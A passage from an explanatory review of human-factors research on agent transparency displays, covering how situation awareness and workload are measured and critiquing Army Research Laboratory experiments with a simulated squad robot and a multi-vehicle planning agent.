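# Do agent transparency displays raise operators' situation awareness, and what do they cost in workload?

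## What transparency displays show and how awareness and workload are measured

A transparency display is an interface that shows a human operator what an autonomous agent is doing, why it is doing it, and what it predicts will happen next. The agent may be a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers, or a program that proposes which drones to send where. It chooses actions or proposes plans with some independence, and the operator decides when to let it proceed and when to step in. The main difficulty is that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and take over effectively when something goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this the automation conundrum. A transparency display should help, but it also puts more on the screen for an operator who may already be busy.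 The experiments therefore measure both what operators know and how hard they have to work to know it.

"Transparency" has two opposite meanings in this field, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". An engineer who builds a remotely operated robot may want seeing-through transparency, so that the operator does not notice the machinery and feels as if she is handling the distant object directly. A transparency display provides seeing-into transparency, which makes the agent conspicuous.

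### What the screen shows and what the operator knows

Situation awareness is knowledge of what is going on in a changing environment. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, the most widely used, divides it into three levels. At level 1 a person perceives the basic elements of the situation, at level 2 she understands what they mean together, and at level 3 she can project what will happen in the near future. Each level builds on the one before. Some researchers reject this definition and treat awareness as a property of a whole team and its equipment, but the transparency experiments mostly use Endsley's.

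*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the SAT model. The model borrows its structure from Endsley's model of situation awareness and sorts the information an agent should show into three levels. SAT level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. SAT level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. SAT level 3 is its predictions of the consequences and the likelihood of success, with the uncertainty attached to both.

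In a hypothetical example, a driverless truck is carrying drinking water to a field hospital, and an operator can stop or reroute it using a tablet.

| Kind of information | Item on the tablet |
| --- | --- |
| SAT level 1 (state and plan) | The truck's position, 60% fuel, and its route along the north road |
| SAT level 2 (reasoning) | South road rejected: the bridge holds 10 tonnes and the truck weighs 14 |
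| SAT level 3 (predicted outcome) | Arrival at 14:20 with 35% fuel left |
| Uncertainty | Arrival could slip to 15:00, because the last report on the north road is six hours old |

SAT levels classify what is on the screen, while the awareness levels with the same numbers classify what is in the operator's head. Suppose the operator glances at the tablet and can repeat that the truck arrives at 14:20. That item belongs to SAT level 3, but she has shown only that she perceived a number. She reaches level 3 awareness if she also knows that the hospital's tank runs dry at 14:00 and sees that the water will come too late. Even without the arrival time on the screen, an experienced operator might estimate it from the truck's position and route. An operator can therefore fall short of full awareness with all three SAT levels on display, or reach it with fewer. Experiments are needed to test whether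 displaying all three SAT levels tends to produce all three levels of awareness.

### Putting questions to the operator

The most direct way to find out what operators know is to ask them factual questions, called awareness probes, and score the answers. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does this by interrupting a simulated task. The researcher first analyses the job to establish what an operator needs to know, then writes probes to test that knowledge. The simulation freezes repeatedly, at moments the operator cannot predict, and the screens go blank while the operator answers. For the truck, the probes might ask which road it is on (perception), why it avoided the other road (comprehension), and whether the water will arrive before the tank is empty (projection). Afterwards the researcher compares the answers with the true state of the simulation, or with the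 answers of experts who had full knowledge of it, and ideally reports the results by awareness level or by question instead of as one total.

SAGAT has the best record of any awareness measure. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a meta-review of 14 systematic reviews, gives its sensitivity as 85.5% across 152 studies, meaning that SAGAT detected a difference in that share of the studies where theory predicted one. Among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as its designer, Endsley, intended, the figure was 94%. The supporting evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews, although these cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. A sensitivity score is also meaningful only if the predicted difference existed, and the transparency experiments are still testing whether there is one.

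What SAGAT can miss depends largely on its probes. A high score means little if the probes leave out something the operator needs. Scoring is objective, but choosing the probes takes expert judgement. Studies of transparency displays also risk using display-dependent probes, whose answers appear only on the more transparent of the displays compared. Because the screen is blank during the questions, an operator who knows where to look for the fuel level, and so doesn't memorise it, gets no credit. This concern is easy to overstate, since the reviews found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. Critics also argue that the questions prompt people to think about things they would otherwise have ignored. None of the 11 studies that checked found that freezing the task harmed performance or raised workload, but whether it alters awareness is still unknown.

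The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) instead asks questions while the task continues. Probes arrive one at a time with the displays still visible, and the researcher records whether each answer is right and how long it took. The operator may postpone a question until a convenient moment. This method suits the view that knowing where to find something quickly is a kind of awareness. It also avoids freezing the task, which *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes could make data hard to collect on a real road. But SPAM's sensitivity was only 64%. Its scores also correlate with workload, which is a problem for researchers trying to separate the two, and operators who can postpone a question tend to answer it when they are least busy. In six of 15 studies, the questions themselves harmed performance or increased workload.

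### Asking operators to rate themselves

With SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, operators rate their own awareness in a questionnaire after a trial. It is much easier to run than SAGAT because nobody has to write new questions for each task or stop the simulation. Salmon et al., in *Situation awareness measurement*, credit the method to Taylor in 1990 and list it with SAGAT among the established techniques.

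People cannot report what they do not know they have missed. An operator who never noticed that the truck had changed roads may feel well informed. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation, probably because SART largely measures confidence. In one study that measured both the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence in them, SART scores rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased. Operators whose mission went well also tend to think they understood it, which raises their ratings.

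The choice of measure matters when interpreting transparency experiments, since some used SAGAT, some SART, and a few both. In one experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, SAGAT showed a benefit of transparency and SART did not. Operators' confidence is also worth measuring, because an operator who wrongly believes she understands the situation will not look for what she is missing. But a display that raises only SART scores may have made operators feel informed without improving their awareness.

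Some researchers skip both kinds of question and infer awareness from how well people perform. This inference is unreliable because a well-informed operator can still choose badly, and an ignorant one can accept a good plan by luck. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate association between awareness and task performance. Estimates of this association need care, because selecting results by statistical significance makes effects look larger than they are. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticise an earlier synthesis by Endsley for selecting results this way. Better decisions are valuable whatever produced them, but they should be reported separately from gains in awareness.

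### Measuring workload

Mental workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental resources. Most experimenters measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that operators complete during a task or straight after. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments. The finished index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of the six.

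In *NASA-TASK LOAD INDEX (NASA-TLX); 20 YEARS LATER*, Hart (2006), one of the questionnaire's two developers, looked back at 550 studies that had used or reviewed it. Hart judged it reasonably easy to use and reliably sensitive to experimentally important changes in a task. But it can miss changes in workload that matter when evaluating transparency displays. The average score can stay the same while mental demand falls and time pressure rises. A rating given at the end of a twenty-minute mission may also fail to reflect thirty seconds in which the operator was overwhelmed, even though those seconds may matter most. Other measures have limits too. In *Behavioral Indicators*, a paper on control rooms, Braarud and Pignoni (2023) conclude that it is difficult to determine the nature of excessive workload with any of the available techniques.

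Eye tracking doesn't rely on the operator's opinion. A camera records where the eyes rest (fixations), for how long, and how wide the pupils are. Researchers have used these recordings as evidence of both awareness and workload, which makes them hard to interpret. If operators look longer at a display that includes the agent's reasons, they may be learning more or struggling to read it, and the recording would be the same. In driving research, distracted drivers made fewer but longer fixations on the areas that mattered. Fixations are at best a sign of level 1 awareness, because a person can stare at the bridge limit without grasping why it rules out the south road. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or one of its variants, only four found a significant correlation. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also react to emotion and light, and a screen with more symbols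 may be brighter or darker than the one it replaces.

Researchers also measure workload by how well operators do a second task, such as watching a video feed for threats, while they supervise the agent. If operators do worse on the second task with one display than with another, that display presumably leaves them less spare capacity. The measure works only if operators put supervising the agent first. Some will leave the agent unwatched to do well on the second task, and their good scores will then look like low workload.

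Response time is the easiest measure to record and perhaps the hardest to interpret. An operator who takes longer to approve a plan may be slowed by the amount of text, or she may be checking the agent's reasons, as the designers hoped. If she answers quickly, the display may have made the decision clear, or she may have stopped checking. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by considering decision quality together with response time.

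### More to read, less to work out

Two opposed predictions about workload recur throughout the literature. The first is that transparency adds to workload, because operators must find and read each added reason or forecast and relate it to everything else on the screen. Chen and colleagues themselves expected workload to increase with the amount of information.

The second prediction is that transparency saves effort, because an operator who must judge an agent has to understand it somehow. If the tablet does not show why the truck avoided the south road, she must call up a map, look for the bridge, remember the truck's weight and compare the two. A transparent display spares her those steps and keeps the result in view, so she need not hold it in memory. Chen and colleagues also allow for this saving, at least at SAT level 3, where the agent can take over complex calculations about the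 chances of success.

A transparency display can give operators more to read and less to infer at the same time, and the balance should depend on the job. An operator who has to approve or reject a plan needs the reasons anyway, so a good display saves her some inference. One who only monitors a robot and has no decision to make may have little inference to save, but still has to read the extra symbols. The design of the display should also matter, since a forecast drawn on the map next to the route takes less effort to use than the same forecast in a separate window. An unchanged NASA-TLX score is therefore ambiguous. The added information may have had no effect on workload, or reading it may have added about as much work as it saved in inference.

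If a transparency display raises workload overall, the added workload could reduce the gain in awareness. In an inspection task with unmanned vehicles, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. That experiment was not about transparency displays as such, but it gives a reason not to treat awareness and workload as independent.

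### The usual experimental design

Most experiments based on the SAT model compare displays that add one level at a time. The first shows only level 1, the second adds level 2, the third adds level 3, and sometimes a fourth adds uncertainty. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe an example with a robot that accompanies soldiers. The basic display showed information such as the robot's surroundings, location, resources and goal. The second added the main motive behind the robot's current action, such as saving time, and the third added its predictions. The fourth put halos around some icons to mark uncertain information.

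This cumulative design confounds the kind of information with its amount. In the truck example, operators who see the line about the bridge might answer more probes correctly than operators who do not. The reason given in that line may have helped them, or any additional line about the route could have drawn their attention to the route. If they also report more workload, we cannot tell from the experiment whether reasons are hard to process or there was just more to read.

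The displays always add predictions to reasons, so the effect of predictions alone is unknown. This is odd, because Chen and colleagues, whose theory underlies the displays, said explicitly that the SAT levels, unlike Endsley's, need not accumulate. In an emergency, an operator might need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3), without the reasons (level 2). Yet all 17 studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues moved from less transparency to more, and the review leaves to future work the question of which types of information are valuable.

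Separating the effects would take more displays. With level 1 always shown, testing every combination of reasons and predictions takes four displays, or eight if uncertainty is also varied independently. A further control would replace the reasons with equally long but less useful text. All this requires more participants or longer sessions, which is presumably why it is rare. The cumulative design does test whether a full display works better than a bare one, which may be enough for someone deciding whether to install the full display, but it gives little evidence about which information could safely be removed.

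Experiments also differ in how they use the SAT level labels. Some follow Chen and colleagues, who placed uncertainty under level 3, while others add it separately. Two displays labeled "1+2+3" may therefore differ in whether they show uncertainty.

### How much trust, and trust in what

Many of the same experiments ask operators how much they trust the agent. A higher rating is not always better, because an operator who learns from a display that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Chen and colleagues warned against expecting trust to rise with transparency. They hoped instead for calibration, which means reliance that matches how often the agent is right. When calibration fails, operators either misuse the agent by following wrong advice or disuse it by overriding sound advice.

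If an agent makes ten proposals, six of them good, one operator might accept all ten and rate her trust as high. Another, using a different display, might accept only the six good ones and rate her trust as moderate. The first display would score higher on a trust questionnaire, even though the second operator made better decisions. The overall acceptance rate is not a sufficient test either. A third operator who accepts each proposal with a 60% chance, whether or not it is good, relies on the agent about as often as it is right. But on average she makes only 5.2 correct decisions out of ten, fewer than the six made by the operator who accepts everything. Useful calibration means relying on the agent in the specific cases where it is right, so the better experiments count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

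## The autonomous squad member experiments

Some of the Army Research Laboratory's early tests of the SAT model used a simulated robot called the autonomous squad member. The robot carries supplies for a squad of soldiers on foot and navigates to a rally point on its own. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the robot weighs competing goals, such as finishing the current mission and saving resources for the next one. It then picks an action, such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how the action will affect its resources.

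The operator mostly monitors the robot and does not steer it or approve its plans. She has to keep track of what it is doing and how it is faring, and in most of the experiments she also scans a virtual environment for threats. Lakhmani (2019) later used a collaborative exercise with a robot teammate, varying both the robot's transparency and the pattern of communication, but in the experiments below operators make no decisions that could be scored. The results therefore depend almost entirely on what operators can report about the robot. Because the operator only monitors, there is also little she has to infer that a display could tell her instead.

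### Forty-five students and three displays

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) analysed data from 45 college students with an average age of 21. Each student played a soldier who keeps the rest of the squad informed about a robot, and watched a small vehicle icon move along a fixed path on a map. After about 45 minutes of training, everyone went through the same six scenarios in the same order.

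The researchers randomly assigned 15 students to each of three displays:

- The status group saw four icons, for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Each icon was green, yellow or red.
- The hazard group saw the same icons and also coloured zones on the map. A red zone meant possible shelling, jamming or difficult terrain. A green zone meant fire support from friendly units, clear communications or smooth ground.
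- The prediction group saw all of that, plus a second set of icons for the expected state of each resource at the end of the scenario. The opacity of a zone showed whether the information about it was certain.

Boyce and colleagues treat these displays as SAT level 1, levels 1 and 2, and levels 1 to 3. The hazard zones fit level 2 only loosely. In the SAT model, an agent's reasoning includes its constraints, but this robot followed a fixed path and made no visible choice that a display could explain. A student could learn from a red terrain zone why the robot's mechanical condition had worsened, but not why the robot had gone that way.

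Students answered the same eight awareness probes three times per scenario, so each student answered every probe 18 times and gave 144 answers in total. By the second scenario they must have known the questions well, so the scores measure how well people can watch for eight facts they expect to report, which is easier than noticing whatever turns out to matter. Each answer earned credit for the share of correct options it included. The table gives each group's average, with 1.00 as a perfect score.

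| Probe | Status group | Hazard group | Prediction group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which resources are currently green? | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Which resource needs the least concern? | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| When did the current status last change? | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
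| How many hazard zones are visible? | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

### A significant test with no significant comparisons

Boyce and colleagues found that the display significantly affected awareness when four of the probes were taken together (p = 0.014), but not when the probes were taken one at a time. In their abstract, they report that the probes showed no significant differences among the displays, which is true only of the probes taken individually.

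The significant result comes from a multivariate analysis of variance, which compares groups on several scores at once. Boyce and colleagues excluded the three hazard probes because the status group's display did not contain the answers. They also excluded the probe about stops because the spread of scores on it differed too much between groups, which violates an assumption of the test. The remaining probes were about which resources were green, which had last fallen, which needed the least concern, and when the status had last changed.

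A joint test of this kind can find a difference between groups that have the same overall average. Suppose two classes take tests in arithmetic and spelling. One class scores 85% in arithmetic and 75% in spelling, and the other does the reverse, so both average 80%. If pupils who are good at one subject are usually good at the other, it is unusual for a class to be ahead in one and behind in the other, and the joint test may detect this difference.

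Something similar probably happened with the robot. The status group was best at naming the green resources, while the hazard group was best at naming the resources that had last fallen. Scores on these two probes had a correlation of 0.59 across all 45 students, so a group leading on one and trailing on the other is more surprising than either gap alone.

The follow-up tests compared the groups on each probe separately, with a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison to make up for the number of comparisons. None of the differences was significant. The averages over the four probes were 0.78 each for the status and hazard groups and 0.76 for the prediction group. The displays may have changed which facts students kept track of, but there is no sign that a fuller display helped them keep track of more.

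These averages do not support Boyce and colleagues' hypothesis that awareness rises with each added level of information, though they claim partial support for it. The effect size they give for the joint test measures how well the best weighted combinations of the four scores separate the groups, not how far the average moved, so 0.37 may sound large without meaning that average awareness rose much.

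The experiment is not good evidence against a benefit either. With 15 people per group, a simple comparison of two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is 11 to 22 percentage points on these four probes. The experiment could easily have missed a useful gain, or a loss, of five or ten points. The researchers call the sample inadequate and suggest treating the study as a pilot.

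The hazard and prediction groups differed even less. Boyce and colleagues kept six probes for this comparison, including two about hazards, and the joint test gave p = 0.978. None of the eight probes was about what would happen next, even though the prediction group had a forecast for every resource, so this result is not good evidence that predictions and uncertainty add nothing.

### What a display-dependent probe shows

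The status group's scores on the last three probes in the table depend on its display, which did not show the hazards. The status group scored 0.31 on "Why were the resources reduced?", compared with 0.86 for the hazard group and 0.79 for the prediction group. This was the largest difference between the groups on any probe.

Averaged over all eight probes, the scores are 0.63 for the status group, 0.80 for the hazard group and 0.78 for the prediction group. The hazard group scored 17 percentage points higher than the status group on all eight probes, but only about two points higher on the five that everyone could answer. Most of the apparent benefit of the hazard display therefore comes from the decision to ask about hazards.

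It is unclear what the status group's low scores measure. Boyce and colleagues note that the correct answer to a question about information the display did not show would have been "I don't know". A score of 0.31 may therefore reflect how often students recognised that they couldn't know, or how they guessed. In the hazard group, students who were better at naming the green resources were also better at naming the last hazard (a correlation of 0.89), but in the status group they were worse at it (−0.58). The hazard question can hardly have measured the same ability in both groups, so Boyce and colleagues were right to remove these probes from the comparison of all three displays.

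The hazard display's zones were added to provide such information. If the robot's communications icon turns red, a soldier wants to know whether the enemy is jamming the signal or the radio has broken. She can usually find out from the hazard display but not from the status display. It would be odd to dismiss this advantage as an artefact of the questions, and anyone choosing between the two displays should count it in favour of the hazard display.

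The reply is correct, but it supports a narrower claim than "transparency improves situation awareness". A display-dependent probe tests whether operators notice, understand and remember what the designers added. They don't always do so. The prediction group missed about a fifth of the credit on the question about causes, even though the map in front of them showed the hazard zones. The probe cannot show that the information was worth adding, because operators would also do better on a probe about the robot's serial number if their display showed it.

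Judging the value of a display-dependent gain therefore requires evidence from outside the probe. Researchers must have a separate reason to believe that operators need the fact, preferably a job analysis they completed before designing the display. Soldiers plausibly need to know about jamming and shelling. Researchers must also include shared probes, which every group can answer, to check that the added facts have not made operators lose track of others. Boyce and colleagues included such probes, and the hazard group did no worse on them overall.

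Their experiment lacked a probe whose answer appeared on none of the displays but was easier to work out from the fuller ones. For example, students could have been told that the jamming zone was about to widen and asked whether the robot would still be in contact at its next waypoint. Better scores from students with the fuller displays would show that they had used the hazard information to understand something new, and would be much harder to dismiss as reading back what was on the screen.

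The simulation probably also exaggerates the advantage, because the status group could learn about the surroundings only from a display that left out the hazards. A real soldier walking beside the robot can see rough ground and hear mortar fire, so she would often know the cause of a problem without the screen. The hazard display might then matter mainly for things she cannot perceive, such as jamming.

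### Trust, workload and the predictions nobody mentioned

Boyce and colleagues also asked students about trust before and after the six scenarios. On a questionnaire about automation in general, with items such as "I can trust automated systems", the hazard group's score rose from 57 to 61, while the status group's fell from 55 to 53 and the prediction group's from 61 to 60. The difference in changes across the groups was barely significant (p = 0.045), and no pairwise comparison was significant. On a second questionnaire, about how often this robot would behave as it should, there was no significant difference in changes across the groups (p = 0.677).

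*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust*, a short conference paper by the same four researchers (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), is more positive. Participants who received more transparency information reported higher trust. The researchers conclude that the display is effective for "appropriate trust calibration", but comparing trust ratings alone cannot establish calibration.

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction*, also compared three levels of information, with a robot crossing simulated urban environments. They too claim better-calibrated trust without excess workload, but they state that more transparency did not support situation awareness. The same four people wrote all three of these 2015 publications, and the designs are similar enough that some or all of the results may come from the same participants,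 so the publications should not count as three independent tests.

Workload did not differ detectably in the experiment with 45 students. The average NASA-TLX scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 38 for the status group, 37 for the hazard group and 41 for the prediction group, but with groups this small, a sizeable increase could have gone undetected. Boyce and colleagues also asked for a workload rating from 1 to 5 during each scenario, in case a questionnaire at the end missed something. Those ratings did not differ across the displays in any of the six scenarios.

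The researchers asked the students which objects on the screen they had used or found useful, and they could name more than one. In the hazard group, 11 of the 15 named the zones. In the prediction group, only three named the zones, 12 named the current status icons, and nobody named the predicted status icons or the uncertain zones.

Boyce and colleagues suggest that people with a lot of information relied on the basic information, and that the predicted icons may have looked too much like the current ones. A simpler explanation is that students had no reason to look at a forecast, because all 144 questions they answered were about the present or the past. On either explanation, the equal awareness scores of the hazard and prediction groups are weak evidence about what predictions could do for an operator who needed them. The prediction group also did well on the hazard probes even though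 they rarely called the zones useful, so operators' opinions of a display are not a reliable guide to what they have learned from it.

### Adding questions about what the robot expects

In the laboratory's next version of the task, the robot had something to explain, and operators answered questions about its predictions. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, sent the robot along a route with obstacles and compared four displays. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, also tested four displays, with 60 participants who monitored the robot while looking for threats.

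Each participant in the 2017 experiment used all four of the cumulative displays described earlier: basic, reasons (the robot's main motive), predictions and uncertainty. The order varied from person to person. Comparing each person's results across the displays removes much of the variation between people that makes groups of 15 so uninformative.

The display levels are defined differently from those in the experiment by Boyce and colleagues. Hazards were part of "level 2" in that experiment, but here they were part of "level 1", because even the basic display included the robot's perception of its surroundings. Comparing "level 1" with "level 2" therefore tests something different in each experiment. The change also removed the main reason results depended on the display in the earlier experiment, since every participant could now see what surrounded the robot.

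*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes the 2016 displays and questions in detail. The predictions appeared as an icon with red blocks beside it, where one block meant low expected use of a resource, two meant moderate use and three meant severe use. The display that included uncertainty made some blocks semi-opaque. One solid block and one faint block meant that the robot would certainly use a little of the resource and might use a moderate amount. If a hazard's exact location was uncertain, its icon sat inside a larger, fainter area.

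When the robot met an obstacle, it took some action and the simulation paused. Participants then answered SAGAT-style questions about the robot's status (perception), its reasoning (comprehension) and the projected outcomes of its actions (projection). SAGAT's rule is that operators should not be able to predict the pauses, but here a participant could learn that they followed obstacles and check the robot's display just before the questions. The scores may therefore reflect what operators notice when something has alerted them, which is probably more than they know during a quiet stretch.

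Participants scored equally well with all four displays on questions about the robot's status. They scored higher with the predictions display than with the reasons display on questions about the robot's reasoning, and higher than with either the basic or the reasons display on questions about projected outcomes. Adding uncertainty did not raise scores further on any of the questions.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, which summarises the 2017 experiment, reports effect sizes (η²) of 0.061 and 0.066 for comprehension and projection. η² is the share of the variation in scores associated with the display, so these values suggest a modest effect, about 6% of the variation in awareness scores. Much of the rest would come from differences between people and between the situations they faced.

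The two publications very probably draw on the same data. Bhaskara's account of the 2016 results and the laboratory's own account of the 2017 results agree on which comparisons were significant for perception, comprehension and projection, and on which displays earned less trust than the predictions display. Two separate experiments are unlikely to agree this closely, especially since one of the shared results is rather odd. Neither abstract mentions the other publication. Unless the participants are shown to be different, it is safer to treat the pair as one experiment to avoid counting a single finding twice.

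### What the gains in understanding and prediction mean

The better scores on projected outcomes are the easiest to explain, because the robot's forecast appeared on the predictions display and was missing from the basic and reasons displays. The answers to these questions therefore depended at least partly on what the display showed, and a participant who reported that the robot predicted severe battery use may just have counted three red blocks. The forecast is still useful to a squad deciding whether to rely on the robot for another hour, but the better scores should not count as full evidence that the display improved operators' own ability to anticipate outcomes.

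The better scores on reasoning are more interesting because both displays in that comparison showed the icon for the robot's motive, so access to the motive cannot explain the gain. Predictions seem to have helped people understand reasons they could already see. For example, if the robot leaves the direct path and its motive icon stands for time, the detour may look like a mistake. A forecast that the longer path gets the robot there sooner would make sense of the motive. Of all the squad robot experiments, this comparison gives the best evidence that transparency can improve understanding beyond the facts it adds to the screen.

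The predictions display beat the reasons display on these questions, but neither significantly beat the basic display, which lacked the motive icon. If seeing the robot's motive helps people understand its reasoning, the basic display should clearly have come last. Showing the motive on its own produced no detectable benefit, and the results suggest it may even have left people slightly worse off.

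The basic display may partly explain this result. According to the laboratory's summary, it showed "the current highest influence on its reasoning". If that is accurate, participants had some information about the robot's reasoning in every condition, and the step from level 1 to level 2 was smaller than the labels imply. The motive icon may also have been hard to interpret until a forecast gave it context, or the reasons display may have performed poorly by chance in this sample. The experiment cannot show which of these explanations is correct, and an effect that depends on a single pairwise comparison should be replicated before designers rely on it.

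Participants did not score significantly lower with the uncertainty display than with the predictions display. Bhaskara nevertheless takes the result to support the view that too much information can be a bad thing, because the advantages of the predictions display over the basic one did not carry over to the display with uncertainty. That pattern does not show that the predictions and uncertainty displays differ from each other. The laboratory concluded more cautiously that the added information about uncertainty was not necessary for awareness in this task.

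The task may also have given uncertainty information little chance to help. Knowing that a forecast is uncertain helps operators when they can prepare for a worse outcome, for example by rerouting the robot, but these operators could not. If the questions asked for the robot's most likely outcome, the faint blocks could only make a simple answer harder to read. A fairer test would ask how bad the outcome might be, or let operators act on the answer.

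Trust followed the same pattern as the projection scores. Participants rated their trust higher with the predictions display than with the basic or reasons displays (η² = 0.097). Ratings dipped slightly, but not significantly, when the display added uncertainty. Without a record of how often the forecasts came true, we cannot tell whether the lower ratings were more or less justified.

Workload ratings did not differ across the four displays. This is better evidence than the null result from Boyce and colleagues, because the study had more participants and each of them used every display. It suggests that the extra icons did not make the work feel harder, even for people who had a second task.

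Selkowitz and colleagues report that the more transparent displays also led to greater "cognitive processing", which they assessed separately from workload. Like a longer gaze, this could mean more thought about the robot or more effort to decode a busier screen. The higher awareness scores slightly favour the first interpretation, since effort spent on decoding alone should not produce better answers. Still, the finding is a reason not to conclude from the unchanged workload ratings that the added information took no extra effort to process.

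Bhaskara's review counted five studies of agent transparency and found that only one, the 2016 paper by Selkowitz and colleagues, measured situation awareness. The review did not include two 2015 publications from the same laboratory that had measured awareness and found no clear gain. Its readers would therefore have concluded that the only test of transparency's effect on awareness had succeeded.

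### When the robot makes mistakes

All of this work focused on how much the robot disclosed. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, also varied the robot's reliability. Participants looked for targets while watching a simulated squad and its robot move through a training environment. Each participant experienced all four combinations of two reliability levels and two transparency levels, the higher of which added in-depth reasons.

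Neither transparency nor reliability had a significant effect on situation awareness, workload or how well participants detected targets. The target detection result adds to the earlier workload ratings because it measures performance rather than how busy participants felt. If the fuller explanations had drawn much attention away from the environment, participants should have missed more targets. This is reassuring about workload, but participants could also have protected their scores by ignoring the explanations, which would also explain why their awareness did not change.

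The awareness result may be compatible with the one from 2016 and 2017, despite appearing to contradict it. In the earlier experiment, awareness improved when the display added predictions, while adding the robot's motive made no detectable difference. Wright and colleagues gave operators deeper reasons and again found no difference. Together, the two experiments fit the idea that an operator who only monitors a robot gains more from seeing its predictions than from seeing its reasons. But neither experiment tested that idea directly, since neither showed operators the predictions without the reasons.

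The robot's reliability did affect trust, and Wright and colleagues conclude that it may influence participants' perceptions of the robot more than transparency does. Errors had a "profound and lasting effect" on how reliable participants expected the robot to be in future, and made them less confident in their own assessments of its reliability. The U.S. Army's press release about the study, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, stresses that confidence in the robot fell after a mistake even when the robot was transparent about its reasoning.

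That outcome is not obviously bad, even though the explanations did not protect trust, because a mistake is real evidence against the robot. Calibration depends on whether the operator's distrust is limited to the conditions in which the robot is likely to fail. Suppose the robot misjudges a doorway because smoke covers its camera, and the display makes that clear. A well-calibrated operator would then be wary of the robot in smoke but still rely on it in clear air. If she doubts it everywhere, the explanation has not calibrated her trust. Overall ratings of trust and reliability do not distinguish between these two reactions.

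Because errors had a lasting effect on trust and every participant saw both the reliable and the unreliable robot, those who saw the errors early may also have doubted the robot that made none. Varying the order of the conditions spreads these doubts evenly but doesn't remove them, so the two robots look more alike than they would to people who had seen only one. The true effect of errors on trust may therefore be larger than the measured one. Memories of earlier errors could also have hidden an effect of transparency on trust, if they outweighed the robot's later explanations.

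## The planning agent for defending a base with unmanned vehicles

The squad robot's operators had no decisions to make. In another set of experiments, the Army Research Laboratory and its collaborators gave operators an agent that recommends plans and is sometimes wrong, so researchers could score how operators used the information on the screen as well as how they felt about it.

The experiments were part of IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a project that the US Department of Defense funded. "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any kind. IMPACT partly aimed to build an agent that could recommend "plays", which are templates for common jobs, such as scouting a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, IMPACT's own interfaces,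 meant for trained military personnel, let an operator change the constraints the agent considers and ask for more of its rationale. The experiments used a simpler simulated agent and college students, who could only choose between the plans it offered.

### One mission, step by step

The operator supervises six vehicles: two in the air, two on the ground and two on the water. While she watches their positions and condition, four messages arrive. They may contain a patrol report, news about a vehicle or a statement of what the commander wants, and only two of them bear on the coming decision. Then the mission arrives. The agent recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as a backup. The operator compares the plans on factors such as speed, sensor coverage and what each vehicle can do, and picks one.

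Plan A was the wrong choice in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked information the operator could know, such as a change in the commander's intent or new intelligence, not because it had miscalculated. Suppose the agent recommends its fastest aircraft to inspect a suspicious boat, but the operator has received a message that the commander doesn't want the crew alerted. The operator can work out that a slower, quieter vehicle would be better if she remembers the message and sees that the agent is choosing for speed.

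A transparency display can help operators catch this kind of error. When an agent reasons soundly from incomplete information, operators can compare its reasons with what they know and spot the gap. Bhaskara also notes that the supporting information on the screen was always accurate in the first experiment. If a faulty sensor had led the agent to report clear weather in fog, the display would have shown a false reason, and operators might have accepted a bad plan more readily because of it. The results below therefore apply to an agent with incomplete information and may not carry over to one with false information.

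### What each display added

Mercado and colleagues reported the first experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). A group led by Kimberly Stowers then ran a second with a redesigned screen. The table gives examples of what operators could see in each experiment.

| Kind of information | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
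| Plan | A short instruction, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat" | Vehicle positions and proposed routes on a map |
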